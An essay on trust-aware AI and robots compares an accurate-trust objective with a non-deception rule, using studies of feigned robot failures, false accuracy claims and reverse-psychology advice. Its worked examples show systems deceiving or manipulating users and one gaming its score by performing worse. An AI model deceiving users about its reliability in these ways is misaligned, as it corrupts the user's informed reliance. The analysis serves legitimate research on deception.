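# Accurate User Trust as a Goal, or Non-Deception as a Rule, for AI Systems

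## Two instructions for a system that affects its user's trust

People who use automated systems must decide how far to rely on them. A pilot decides whether to leave the autopilot engaged, and someone with a medical question decides whether to check a chatbot's answer. Such decisions depend in large part on trust, which here means a person's belief about how reliably a system will do a task and their resulting willingness to rely on it. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines for decades, largely because people keep relying on automation that fails them and ignoring automation that would help.

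Some systems are now trust-aware, which means they estimate how far their users trust them and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Such a system might give a sceptical user a longer explanation, or show a complacent one a warning. Its designers have to tell it what to do with the estimate. They can give it an outcome target, an instruction to bring about a result in the user, in this case an accurate belief about how reliable the system is. Or they can give it a non-deception constraint, a rule that excludes deceptive and manipulative acts whatever their result. The two instructions usually lead to the same action, since telling people the truth is a good way to inform them. They differ when a false signal would leave the user better informed, or when an honest one leaves the user wrong.

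### Calibrated trust

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in technology. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the system inform this attitude, which shapes an intention that may or may not lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a controller but not switch it on, because there is no time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People's use of a machine is therefore an imperfect guide to their beliefs about it.

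Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. In an example from Lee and See, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

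Calibration differs from caution. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

A user's overall level of trust can also be accurate when their trust in particular cases is not. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it follows particular functions of the system or particular moments. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on easy cases and 81% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A user who expects 90% accuracy on every case is right about the average but off by nine percentage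 points on both kinds of case.

People's trust in automation depends partly on how well they think it performs, but also on their understanding of how it works and what they think its designers intended. Lee and See report that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. An instruction that covers only the user's estimate of reliability omits these other grounds for trust.

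### Accurate belief as a target

Let b be the user's belief, as a probability, that the system will be right on the task at hand, and let p be the true probability. The outcome target tells the system to choose the act a (a message, an explanation, a piece of behaviour) that minimises

E[(b − p)² | a]

Squaring the error treats over-trust and under-trust equally and gives large errors much more weight than small ones. The formula uses an expectation because the system cannot be sure how the user will react. With p fixed, the expression splits into (E[b] − p)² + Var(b), so a message can produce the right average belief and still have a high expected squared error. If p is 0.9 and a message leaves half of users at 80% and half at 100%, the average belief is correct, but the expected squared error is 0.01.

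Using squares has a practical justification. Suppose the user could do the task alone with accuracy t, and relies on the system whenever b is greater than t. The user then chooses badly only when t lies between b and p, and loses |p − t| in accuracy. If t is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average loss is (b − p)²/2. A user who thinks a system is right 70% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time, makes an average of two avoidable errors per hundred tasks. This justification depends on its assumptions. It gives an error on a flight deck the same weight as one in a paper mill, and in many settings too much trust does far more harm than too little.

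To use the target, designers need to know p, b, and how b will change in response to each act the system might perform. Estimating p requires a record of how often the system succeeds on tasks of the same kind, and the easy and hard cases show that deciding what counts as the same kind is a substantive choice. Nobody can observe b directly. Designers can ask the user or infer it from reliance, but a user who overrides the system may distrust it or may simply feel confident in their own judgement. Predicting how b will change matters most, because a system with a wrong model of its user could tell falsehoods that do not bring b any closer to p.

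Not knowing p exactly is less of an obstacle than it looks. Designers can score the user's belief against outcomes, writing o = 1 when the system is right and o = 0 when it is wrong. Then

E[(b − o)²] = (b − p)² + p(1 − p)

and since the choice of message does not affect the second term, the ranking of messages stays the same.

That holds only while the system's performance stays fixed. As first written, the target can be met by changing either the user's trust or the system's performance. If the user's trust stays at 70%, a system that is right 90% of the time could bring the error to zero by getting worse. Scoring trust against outcomes prevents this when the user's trust is above one half. With trust at 70%, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 0.13, and dropping to 70% raises the score to 0.21, where lower is better. When trust is below one half, the system can again improve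 its score by getting worse. Anyone who uses the target has to hold performance fixed or reward it separately.

### Non-deception as a constraint

A non-deception constraint limits which acts the system may choose, but it doesn't set a result for the system to reach. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals from constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a moral theory can treat respect for rights as a goal, so that one ought to minimise the total number of rights violations. He called this a "utilitarianism of rights". It has an awkward consequence. If a mob is about to burn down part of a town over some crime, and punishing an innocent person would calm it, a utilitarian of rights may have to punish that person, since one violation would prevent many. Nozick's alternative is to treat rights as side constraints, which an agent must not violate even to reduce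 the number of violations. An agent may still pursue any goal by whatever permitted act serves it best.

The same choice between a goal and a rule arises with deception. A designer could instruct a system to minimise the deception its user suffers. That system might lie to keep the user away from a more dishonest competitor, which a non-deception constraint would forbid. The goal of accurate user trust differs even more from the constraint, because it measures only the user's error and not deception.

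Nozick anticipated the objection that constraints look irrational. If deception is bad because it leaves people with false beliefs, it seems irrational to refuse the one falsehood that would leave the user's belief closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces this apparent paradox to the assumptions that an act is wrong because its results are bad and that the badness of several acts adds up. Nozick rejects this reasoning. He says that people are separate, each with one life, and that a person sacrificed to benefit others gets nothing back from their gain.

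This defence does not fit the case of trust well. In the mob example, an innocent person is harmed and other people benefit. When a system tells its user a helpful falsehood, the person deceived is also the one who benefits, so no one is sacrificed for someone else. The issue is paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices or information for their own good without their consent. Nozick acknowledged that the argument would need further steps to get from a prohibition on sacrificing one person for another to a prohibition on paternalistic force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his material for those steps suggestive but not compelling.

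Nozick's remark about ignorance gives better support. If someone would refuse to deal with you on learning what you were using them for, you are using them as a means, even if they gain enough from the deal to be content in their ignorance. This test applies to a trust-aware system that picks its claims for their effect. Some users might not mind, but any user who knew would also discount the claims differently, and the falsehood would no longer produce the accurate belief that was supposed to justify it.

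Adding a finite penalty for deception to the accuracy goal still permits deception when the gain in accuracy is large enough. Suppose the system minimises (b − p)² + λD, where D is 1 for a deceptive act and 0 otherwise. Since b and p are both probabilities, the squared error can never exceed 1, so any λ above 1 rules out deception in a single exchange. Over a long series of exchanges, however, one lie that improves the user's belief on the next thousand tasks can reduce the total squared error by far more than λ. Giving infinite weight to one's own violations would remove this possibility, but *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* dismisses that approach as a "gimmicky" way of disguising a constraint as a goal.

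### Lying, misleading and deceiving

A rule against deception is only as clear as its definition of deception, and researchers often leave the term undefined. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

Philosophers have been more careful and have disagreed more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to the cemetery to look for a comrade he believes is elsewhere, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied but deceived nobody about where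 his comrade was. A statement can also be a lie even if the hearer disbelieves it.

A person can also mislead by telling the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary has not lied, because she said nothing false, but she has tried to make John believe something false.

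Deception covers both routes and doesn't require a statement. For example, packing a suitcase in view of a suspected thief can deceive him about whether the house will be empty. Unlike lying, deception occurs only if the target forms a false belief. The philosopher Thomas Carson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, defines deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

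Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that a program can check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each player wants. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition when

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
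2. T has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention both have behavioural definitions, which don't require looking inside the machine for a mental state. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. S intends an outcome if S prefers its policy because it secures that outcome, so that another policy would do just as well if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

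Their first example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, T sees the choice, and T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak S is retreating. If T attacks only when S retreats, a weak S gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. Since a strong S defends too, a defending S is still strong with probability 0.9, and T does not attack. When S is weak, all three conditions are met: T acts as if S were strong, S defended to bring that about, and S knows it is weak.

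Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways of preventing this. The first removes S's influence on T's decision from S's training. It produced honest play in the war game but failed in a second game, where S's only job was to tell T which of three numbers had come up. Without that influence, S learned nothing. The second method, shielding, tests each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejects the deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games. Shielding nearly implements Nozick's side constraint, in which an agent pursues its goal only through permitted acts. But the games are tiny. They last one move, T's policy is fixed, and the check covers every possible situation, which would quickly become infeasible in a realistic setting.

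### Manipulation

Manipulation is influencing people in ways that bypass their reasoning or exploit its weaknesses, usually without their noticing. It need not involve a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes the tactic of making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on your advice. An AI system could try this to increase a user's reliance on it without saying anything about its own accuracy.

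Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition and organised the competing ones around four marks.

- **Incentive.** Influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and seeing whether any of them pass through the person, although drawing the right diagram is often hard.
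- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning for the influence, and does not merely stumble into it. There is no agreed way to measure this, especially in language models, whose picture of the world is not open to inspection.
- **Covertness.** The person does not know how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use this to separate manipulation from its neighbours: people who are aware of the influence and accept it are being persuaded, and people who are aware and do not accept it are being coerced.
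- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off. Worse off than what is a contested question, because people change without any system's help and many changes are good for them.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and warn against the simplest safe rule, which would count every intentional influence as manipulative. For example, a program that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change its students' beliefs, and it would be useless without that incentive.

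A trust-aware system with an outcome target has the first two marks of manipulation by design, because its score depends on what the user believes and it chooses its actions using a model of how they will change that belief. Whether it manipulates the user therefore depends on covertness and harm.

### An example with two messages

A hypothetical system answers questions correctly 90% of the time. It has information showing both this accuracy rate and that its user discounts whatever it claims. It can send the user one of two messages about its accuracy.

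| Message | User's belief afterwards | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "I am right 90% of the time" | 70% | (0.70 − 0.90)² = 0.04 |
| "I am right 99% of the time" | 88% | (0.88 − 0.90)² = 0.0004 |

Under the outcome target, the system says "99%", because this falsehood cuts the error in the user's trust by a factor of a hundred. Under the non-deception constraint, it may say "90%", which leaves the user's trust 20 points too low, but it must not say "99%". The difference matters if the user would be right 80% of the time alone. After hearing "90%", that user works alone and makes twenty errors per hundred tasks, where the system would have made ten. A user who would be right only 60% of the time alone relies on the system after either message, so the falsehood doesn't improve the result.

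The conflict depends on the user discounting what the system says. A user who takes the system at its word believes 90% on hearing "90%", with no error, and 99% on hearing "99%", with an error of 0.0081. For that user, the honest message also best meets the target. But suppose the system cannot tell which kind of user it has. To minimize the expected error, it should still send the false message unless the chance of a literal-minded user is above about 83%, so a fairly modest suspicion that the user discounts is enough to justify the falsehood under the target.

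The statement "99%" may not be a lie, because the system intends the user to believe something close to the truth rather than 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses this kind of case, in which a speaker makes an untruthful statement to a distrustful hearer to produce a true belief, and concludes that it is not a lie on the traditional definition. A constraint that prohibited only lies in that sense would permit the message.

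Whether the message deceives depends on how the user gets from 99% to 88%. If the user thinks the system sincerely rates itself at 99% but is overconfident, they have a false belief about the system's own estimate. The system does not share that belief, and caused it in order to change how much the user relies on the system. The user would have trusted the system less if they had learned that the real estimate was 90%. This satisfies all three of Ward's conditions. If the user instead assumes that every such system inflates its figures, and reads "99%" as a conventional way of saying "somewhere in the high eighties", the statement works more like a code, and it is hard to name a proposition about which the system has deceived the user.

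It is no easier to settle whether the system manipulates the user. The influence is covert if the user does not know that the system picked the figure for its effect. Under one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an act harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. By that definition, a user who would otherwise have heard "90%" and worked alone has not been harmed. A defender of the constraint will say that losing control over one's own evidence is also a harm, which returns to the dispute about paternalism.

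The honest message, "90%", is a correct piece of stated confidence, the probability of being right that a system reports. The user's 70% is a misreading, a wrong belief drawn from an accurate signal, but the system knows that the user will misread it. Some philosophers hold that one can deceive by omission, by intentionally allowing someone to acquire or keep a false belief. Others say that this merely leaves the person uncorrected. On the broader view, a system that says only "90%" when it could show the user its record may be breaking the constraint that seemed to require that message.

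## A robot that fails on purpose to lower its partner's trust

A system can change its user's trust without making any claim about itself, by doing a task well or badly. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that clears a table with a human partner and considers the partner's trust when choosing what to pick up next. The original problem was too little trust. In one study, participants had stopped the arm from moving a wine glass it could handle, because they were afraid the glass would break. The researchers then simulated a robot that does drop glasses. For a trusting partner, the best plan the software found was to fail on purpose at easier objects.

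### Trust as a hidden variable

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and the partner either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team earns these rewards:

| | Water bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Partner steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

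A success by the robot is worth more than an intervention by its partner because it saves the partner effort. Dropping a sealed bottle does no harm, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks.

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation cannot be observed. The robot can detect which objects remain on the table but not how much its partner trusts it, so it assigns a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities after every move. A partner who steps in probably has low trust, while one who lets the arm take the glass probably has high trust. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the task. An action can be worth taking because it earns reward now, reveals the partner's trust, or changes that trust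 in a way that makes later rewards more likely.

Planning like this requires predicting how trust changes after each outcome and what a partner with a given level of trust will do. Chen and colleagues estimated both from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the arm, chose whether to step in, and answered a four-question trust survey after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, with larger drops when more was at stake. It stayed level or dropped slightly when the participant stepped in.

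To predict the partner's choice, the model converts trust into a belief b, the partner's probability that the robot will succeed with the object in question. The chance that the partner lets the robot continue is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure)

For the glass, v = 12b − 9, so the partner is as likely to step in as not when b is 75%. For a bottle, v = b, which is never negative, so even a partner with no trust lets the arm try half the time. The arm can therefore use bottles to raise or lower trust while losing little. The evidence that trust affects these choices is fairly weak, though, because a model that ignored trust fitted the participants' decisions nearly as well with fewer parameters (a log-likelihood of −156.40, against −153.37 with trust).

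### Tests with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues tested the planner on people twice, and both times the robot succeeded with every object it tried. They compared this robot with one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable objects. The trust-aware robot moved the three bottles first, then the can, and finally the glass.

In the online test with 201 participants, teams with the trust-aware robot earned more reward (p = 0.006, a small-to-medium effect of d = 0.4). People stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm in the laboratory, ten with each version. Nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The laboratory effect was much larger (d = 1.5), but this estimate is rough because each group had only ten people.

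These results support building trust honestly, by having the robot show what it can do with cheap objects before it attempts an expensive one. They provide no evidence about deliberate failure, because neither robot failed on purpose.

### Deliberate failure in simulation

Chen and colleagues then gave the robot in their model a 0.9 probability of dropping the glass. Letting it try now has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the partner steps in. The robot also cannot leave the glass alone, because the task continues until the table is clear.

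At first the simulated robot could not fail on purpose. Its best plan was to reach for the glass straight away, since people trust it least at the start and are most likely to step in then. The researchers then added deliberate failure to its possible actions and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so that the robot would lose at most 0.9 points instead of 3 by failing with all three bottles.

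In the new plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test the partner's trust. If the partner steps in, their trust is probably already low, and the robot moves on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the partner lets it take the can, their trust is probably high, so the robot fails at the bottles on purpose and reaches for the glass last, when the partner will probably step in.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned a mean reward of −1.36, against −1.65 for a policy designed to keep trust as high as possible. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020), the journal version published two years later, reports −1.33 and −1.67 and describes the effect as small. A broken glass lowers the reward by 9 points, so the earlier gain of 0.29 equals about one fewer broken glass in thirty runs.

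It is also hard to say how much of that gain comes from feigned failure, because the trust-maximising robot had a different goal. Chen and colleagues do not report results for the natural comparison, a robot that maximises team reward under the same conditions but cannot fail on purpose. The planner's choice to feign failure implies that doing so increases expected reward in the model, but not by how much. The simulation does show that a robot can hurt its team by making itself as trusted as possible.

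Two other limits matter for choosing between accurate trust as a goal and non-deception as a rule. No human partner worked with this policy. The researchers describe it as calibrating trust, but its objective was team reward, with no term for the accuracy of the partner's belief. Team reward would be slightly higher if the partner wrongly thought that the robot *always* drops glasses than if the partner knew the true rate.

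### Whether a feigned failure deceives

The robot says nothing, so it cannot lie, unlike a robot that advises the opposite of what it believes. It can still deceive by what it does. Consider the proposition that the robot cannot reliably pick up bottles, and the three conditions that Ward and colleagues set for deception:

1. The robot fails at the bottles because this makes the partner more likely to step in at the glass, so it intentionally causes the partner's decision.
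2. The partner acts on the false proposition. Someone who knew that the failures were staged would have no reason to trust the robot less because of them.
3. The robot's own plan assumes that it can pick up a bottle whenever it tries.

So the feigned failure is deceptive on this definition. A defender could reply that the partner also gains a true belief, that the glass is not safe with the robot, and that this belief is the one that matters. That may be a reason to permit the deception, but it doesn't show that there was none, because the partner reaches the true belief about the glass through a false one about the bottles.

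A deliberate failure can be honest when it reveals a real limitation, as it did with an earlier robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar table-clearing task in which the robot had two limitations its partner did not know about. It could not lift a full water bottle that stood far from its base, and it could not detect one of the bins, so it might push another bin off the table as it moved. The robot would sometimes "fail intentionally" early on by attempting something it could not do, so that the partner would learn to empty the bottle or move the bin. The model weighs what the partner learns against the reward lost in the meantime. In an experiment with people, teams did significantly better with this policy than with policies that assumed the partner would adapt completely to the robot.

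Both robots fail on purpose, but Nikolaidis's robot chooses only *when* to reveal a weakness. It makes a real attempt, so a partner who concludes that it can't do the task is right. Chen's robot could not easily do the same, because its one real weakness was handling the glass, and demonstrating that would usually mean breaking it.

The feigned failure also works only if the partner doesn't suspect it. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that human teammates "will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose". A partner who knew about the policy would ignore the dropped bottles or learn to read them as a signal of danger elsewhere on the table.

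### Whether trust becomes more accurate

Accurate belief was not the robot's objective, but its policy could still be scored on that target. This example leaves out the can and assumes that the partner applies a single level of trust to everything. The robot always succeeds with a bottle when it tries and succeeds with the glass 10% of the time. Its feigned failures lower the partner's trust from 0.9 to 0.4.

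| | True success rate | Squared error at 0.9 | Squared error at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Glass | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Average over the two kinds of object | | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Average over three bottles and one glass | | 0.1675 | 0.2925 |

The feigned failures make the partner's trust more accurate if the glass counts for more than about 39% of the total. They therefore improve accuracy if the two kinds of object count equally, which gives the glass 50%, but reduce it if all four objects count equally, which gives the glass 25%.

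Designers could weight each object by what is at stake. Under the original rewards, the gap between success and failure is 12 points for the glass and 1 point for a bottle, so the glass would get 80% of the weight and feigning failure would score much better on trust accuracy. The weights also depend on which tasks count. By the time the partner's trust has fallen, only the glass is left, so a target that covers only the remaining objects would ignore the partner's false belief about bottles. That belief would count again if the same pair cleared another table tomorrow. An instruction to make trust accurate therefore needs to specify these weights, which here determine whether the robot should deceive its partner under that instruction.

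The problem comes partly from treating trust as one number. Even the best single level, 0.55, leaves an average error of 0.2025 across the two kinds of object. The partner needs high trust for bottles and low trust for glasses, a property of trust that Lee and See call specificity. Chen and colleagues list the single trust score as a limitation, although their model converts it into a separate belief for each object.

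### What people do when a robot fails on cue

As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have tested whether a partner's beliefs become more accurate when a robot feigns failure in order to correct the partner's excessive trust. But researchers often stage robot failures to study trust, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, had one robot wipe shaving cream off people's legs and another feed them. After three trials without errors, the robots began to make deliberate ones, such as stopping early or tipping food off the spoon. At the end, the researchers asked 18 participants whether they had suspected anything, and two said they had thought the errors were intentional. People would probably mistake a deliberate failure for a real one, at least in a short session.

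The effect of a failure on trust is harder to predict. Among ten younger adults, trust in the washing robot fell after the first errors and then recovered, although the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Nine older adults, who were tested only with the feeding robot, showed no significant change in trust, and only four mentioned noticing an error. These groups are small, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them. Still, a robot that plans with one average model of how trust changes, as Chen's does, would sometimes fail at the bottles without lowering its partner's trust.

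Wald and colleagues told their participants afterwards that the errors had been deliberate. Chen's policy has no such step, and a robot that disclosed its deliberate failure before the glass was off the table could undo the intended drop in trust.

The kind of failure also matters. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that would freeze, misplace a piece or fail to grasp one. The robot's ratings for trust and intelligence fell less when it repeated the same failure than when it failed in different ways, so three identical failures with bottles may be a weak way to lower trust. The robot's manner may also change the result. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report that errors made people more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially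 when it was an expressive conversation partner.

Partners might also notice that the robot is failing on purpose. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) tested a robot that teased people during a handover, like ice cream sellers who pull the cone away. Participants noticed the deception and enjoyed it. They rated the robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent than one that made a straightforward handover, but slightly more competent. This result may not carry over from a game to a shared chore. If it does, a partner who spots a feigned failure could conclude that the robot is more skilful than it pretends to be, and let it take the glass.

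### Telling the partner instead

Chen and colleagues justify the feigned failures by saying that human teammates can tell each other what to expect, but their robot arm could not speak. This explains why the arm needed some other signal, but not why the signal had to be false. The researchers had already told participants what each outcome was worth, and they could also have told them that the robot usually drops the glass.

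A robot arm that cannot speak can also show its limits honestly through movement. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a method for a robot whose hand cannot go any further, for instance because a cup is too heavy to lift. The hand stays on the cup while software moves the elbow and shoulder the way the hand would have moved, so the robot strains upwards without lifting anything. It repeats this motion three times. In an online study with 120 people, 95% of those who saw these motions picked the robot's correct goal, compared with 60% of those who saw it repeat the failed action. The first group was also better at identifying why the robot had failed. The method does not cover problems with grasping, so it might not have worked for a slippery glass.

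The journal version adds a reason that would also apply to talking systems. People may ignore a warning when they have learned from experience to rely on the machine. For example, Chen and colleagues write that Tesla drivers may ignore the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel because the autopilot has worked well for thousands of miles.

This is a serious objection, but a warning does not need to be fully convincing. Suppose the robot could tell its partner that it handles bottles well but drops wine glasses nine times out of ten, and the partner only half believes it. The partner's trust in the robot falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for the glass and stays at 0.9 for bottles. By the formula in Chen's model, the chance that the partner steps in at the glass rises from 14% to 95%. The feigned failures, which lower trust to 0.4, would raise that chance to about 98.5%. The warning gives nearly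 the same protection without the false belief about bottles, and it leaves the partner's trust more accurate overall unless the glass counts for more than 83% of the accuracy measure.

Experiments with conversational systems suggest that words can reduce over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people worked through 30 problems each with advice from a simulated assistant and rated their trust after every one. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The assistant could give a reason its recommendation might be wrong when trust was high, or a reason supporting it when trust was low. This approach cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance,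 but did not help people who trusted too little.

An assistant that works this way can limit itself to true reasons, so it need not deceive anyone. But it chooses which side of the case to present based on how much the user trusts it, and a user who assumes the explanation is balanced could be misled. Telling users about the policy would address most of this concern.

*Conversational Agents Trust Calibration* (Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva, 2022) proposes ways for an agent to lower a user's trust in it during ordinary conversation. It gives sample dialogues but no user tests. In one, a user looking for flights asks whether there is anything cheaper, and the agent replies that there may be, because it does not have access to every provider. This tells the user where the agent's search is unreliable. The agent also says "em" and stretches a syllable to signal uncertainty. This artificial hesitation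 is honest only if the agent really is uncertain, and otherwise it is a small feigned failure. Another agent asks a user why they are ordering fast food for the fourth time that week. This is closer to paternalism than to calibrating trust, since the user's eating habits are unrelated to the agent's reliability.

A system can also refuse to give advice, so that users have no recommendations to over-trust. The agent in *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) does this and asks reflective questions instead. The paper's evidence is qualitative, and users lose any benefit the advice would have had.

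Honest warnings have drawbacks. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026) recommends that navigation agents hedge when their data are uncertain, but cautions that repeated warnings can tire people and that constant hedging may reduce trust in reliable answers. Feigned failure similarly damages trust in the robot's handling of bottles. A system that gives honest warnings can limit this loss of trust by warning only about the tasks it does badly.

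Any of these methods can go wrong if the system misjudges how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from people's behaviour, and none reliably identified when it was high or low. Chen's robot relies on such an estimate when it treats one decision about a can as a test of trust. If it mistakes a doubtful partner for a trusting one, it will fail on purpose in front of someone who was already likely to step in, and lower their opinion of its work with bottles. A talking robot that made the same mistake would give a true warning to someone who did not need it.

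## A robot that advises the opposite of what it believes

Unlike Chen's robot arm, which could mislead its partner only by its actions, a robot that gives advice can say something false. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person during a dangerous search. When the robot's only goal was mission success and it assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it said, its best plan was to recommend the opposite of what it thought the person should do.

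### The search mission

A person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends either wearing protective gear or going without it. The person then decides. Gear takes time to put on, but a person who meets a threat without it gets hurt. With the weights that Guo and colleagues give to health and time, each site costs the team this many points:

| | Threat | No threat |
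|---|---|---|
| Gear | 61 | 50 |
| No gear | 110 | 6 |

The chance of a threat differs from site to site, and every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Gear is worth wearing when the chance is above about 47%. An accurate robot can estimate the chance well from its scan, while the person has only a rough figure from intelligence reports.

Guo and colleagues model trust as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It has two parameters, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones, and average trust is α / (α + β). When the recommendation matches what is in the site, α rises by 10. When it doesn't, β rises by 20, because failures usually affect trust more than successes do. A person who starts with α = 50 and β = 100 has trust of 0.33. One success would raise it to 0.38, while one failure would lower it to 0.29.

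The person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. The rest of the time, a person in the "disuse" model ignores the robot and relies on the intelligence reports. A person in the "reverse psychology" model does the opposite of what the robot recommended.

### Why false advice earns more

Suppose the scan shows a 6% chance of a threat, and the person's trust is one third. Going without gear loses about 12 points on average, and wearing it loses about 51. If the robot truthfully recommends no gear, a contrary person wears it two times in three, for an average loss of 38 points. If the robot falsely recommends gear, the same person goes without it two times in three, and the average loss is 25 points, 13 fewer than with the truthful advice.

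In general, with trust t and a difference of G points between the better and worse action, false advice to a contrary person saves

(1 − 2t) × G

at that site, which is positive whenever trust is below one half. With a person who merely ignores the robot, false advice always loses t × G, because it makes a difference only when the person follows it. In the simulation, the robot never gave false advice when it assumed this kind of person.

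The robot also has a reason to lower a contrary person's trust. Someone with trust of 0.2 reverses the advice 80% of the time, so they are as easy to steer as someone with trust of 0.8, who follows it 80% of the time. The robot has the least influence when trust is near one half, and failures move trust away from one half faster than successes do. If α and β are both 100, a success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52, but a failure lowers it to 0.45. The robot therefore gives false advice even to some people who are slightly more likely than not to follow it, accepting a worse result now for more influence later. An accurate robot's team did better when the contrary person's trust started at 0.33 than when it started at 0.67, with average rewards of −768 and −798 respectively.

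### A bonus for gaining trust

Guo and colleagues' repair is to pay the robot extra whenever its recommendation matches what is in the site, since this is what raises trust. At site k the bonus is

80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

which comes to 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. The bonus is largest early in the mission, when the team has the most time to benefit from higher trust.

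In the example with a 6% chance of a threat, truthful advice has a 94% chance of matching what the site contains, and false advice has a 6% chance. At the first site, truthful advice adds about 27 points of expected bonus, which outweighs the 13 points that false advice would save. At the last site it adds only 0.04 points, so the robot goes back to giving false advice. Keeping the bonus at 30 points throughout would prevent this for a person with trust of one third, but not for one with trust of 0.1, because false advice would then save 31 points.

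### The price of truthful advice

Guo and colleagues ran each combination of robot and person 10,000 times. These are the average results for an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Rewards are negative because they represent losses.

| Robot | Reward with a contrary person | Reward with a person who ignores advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
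| With trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Truthful | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

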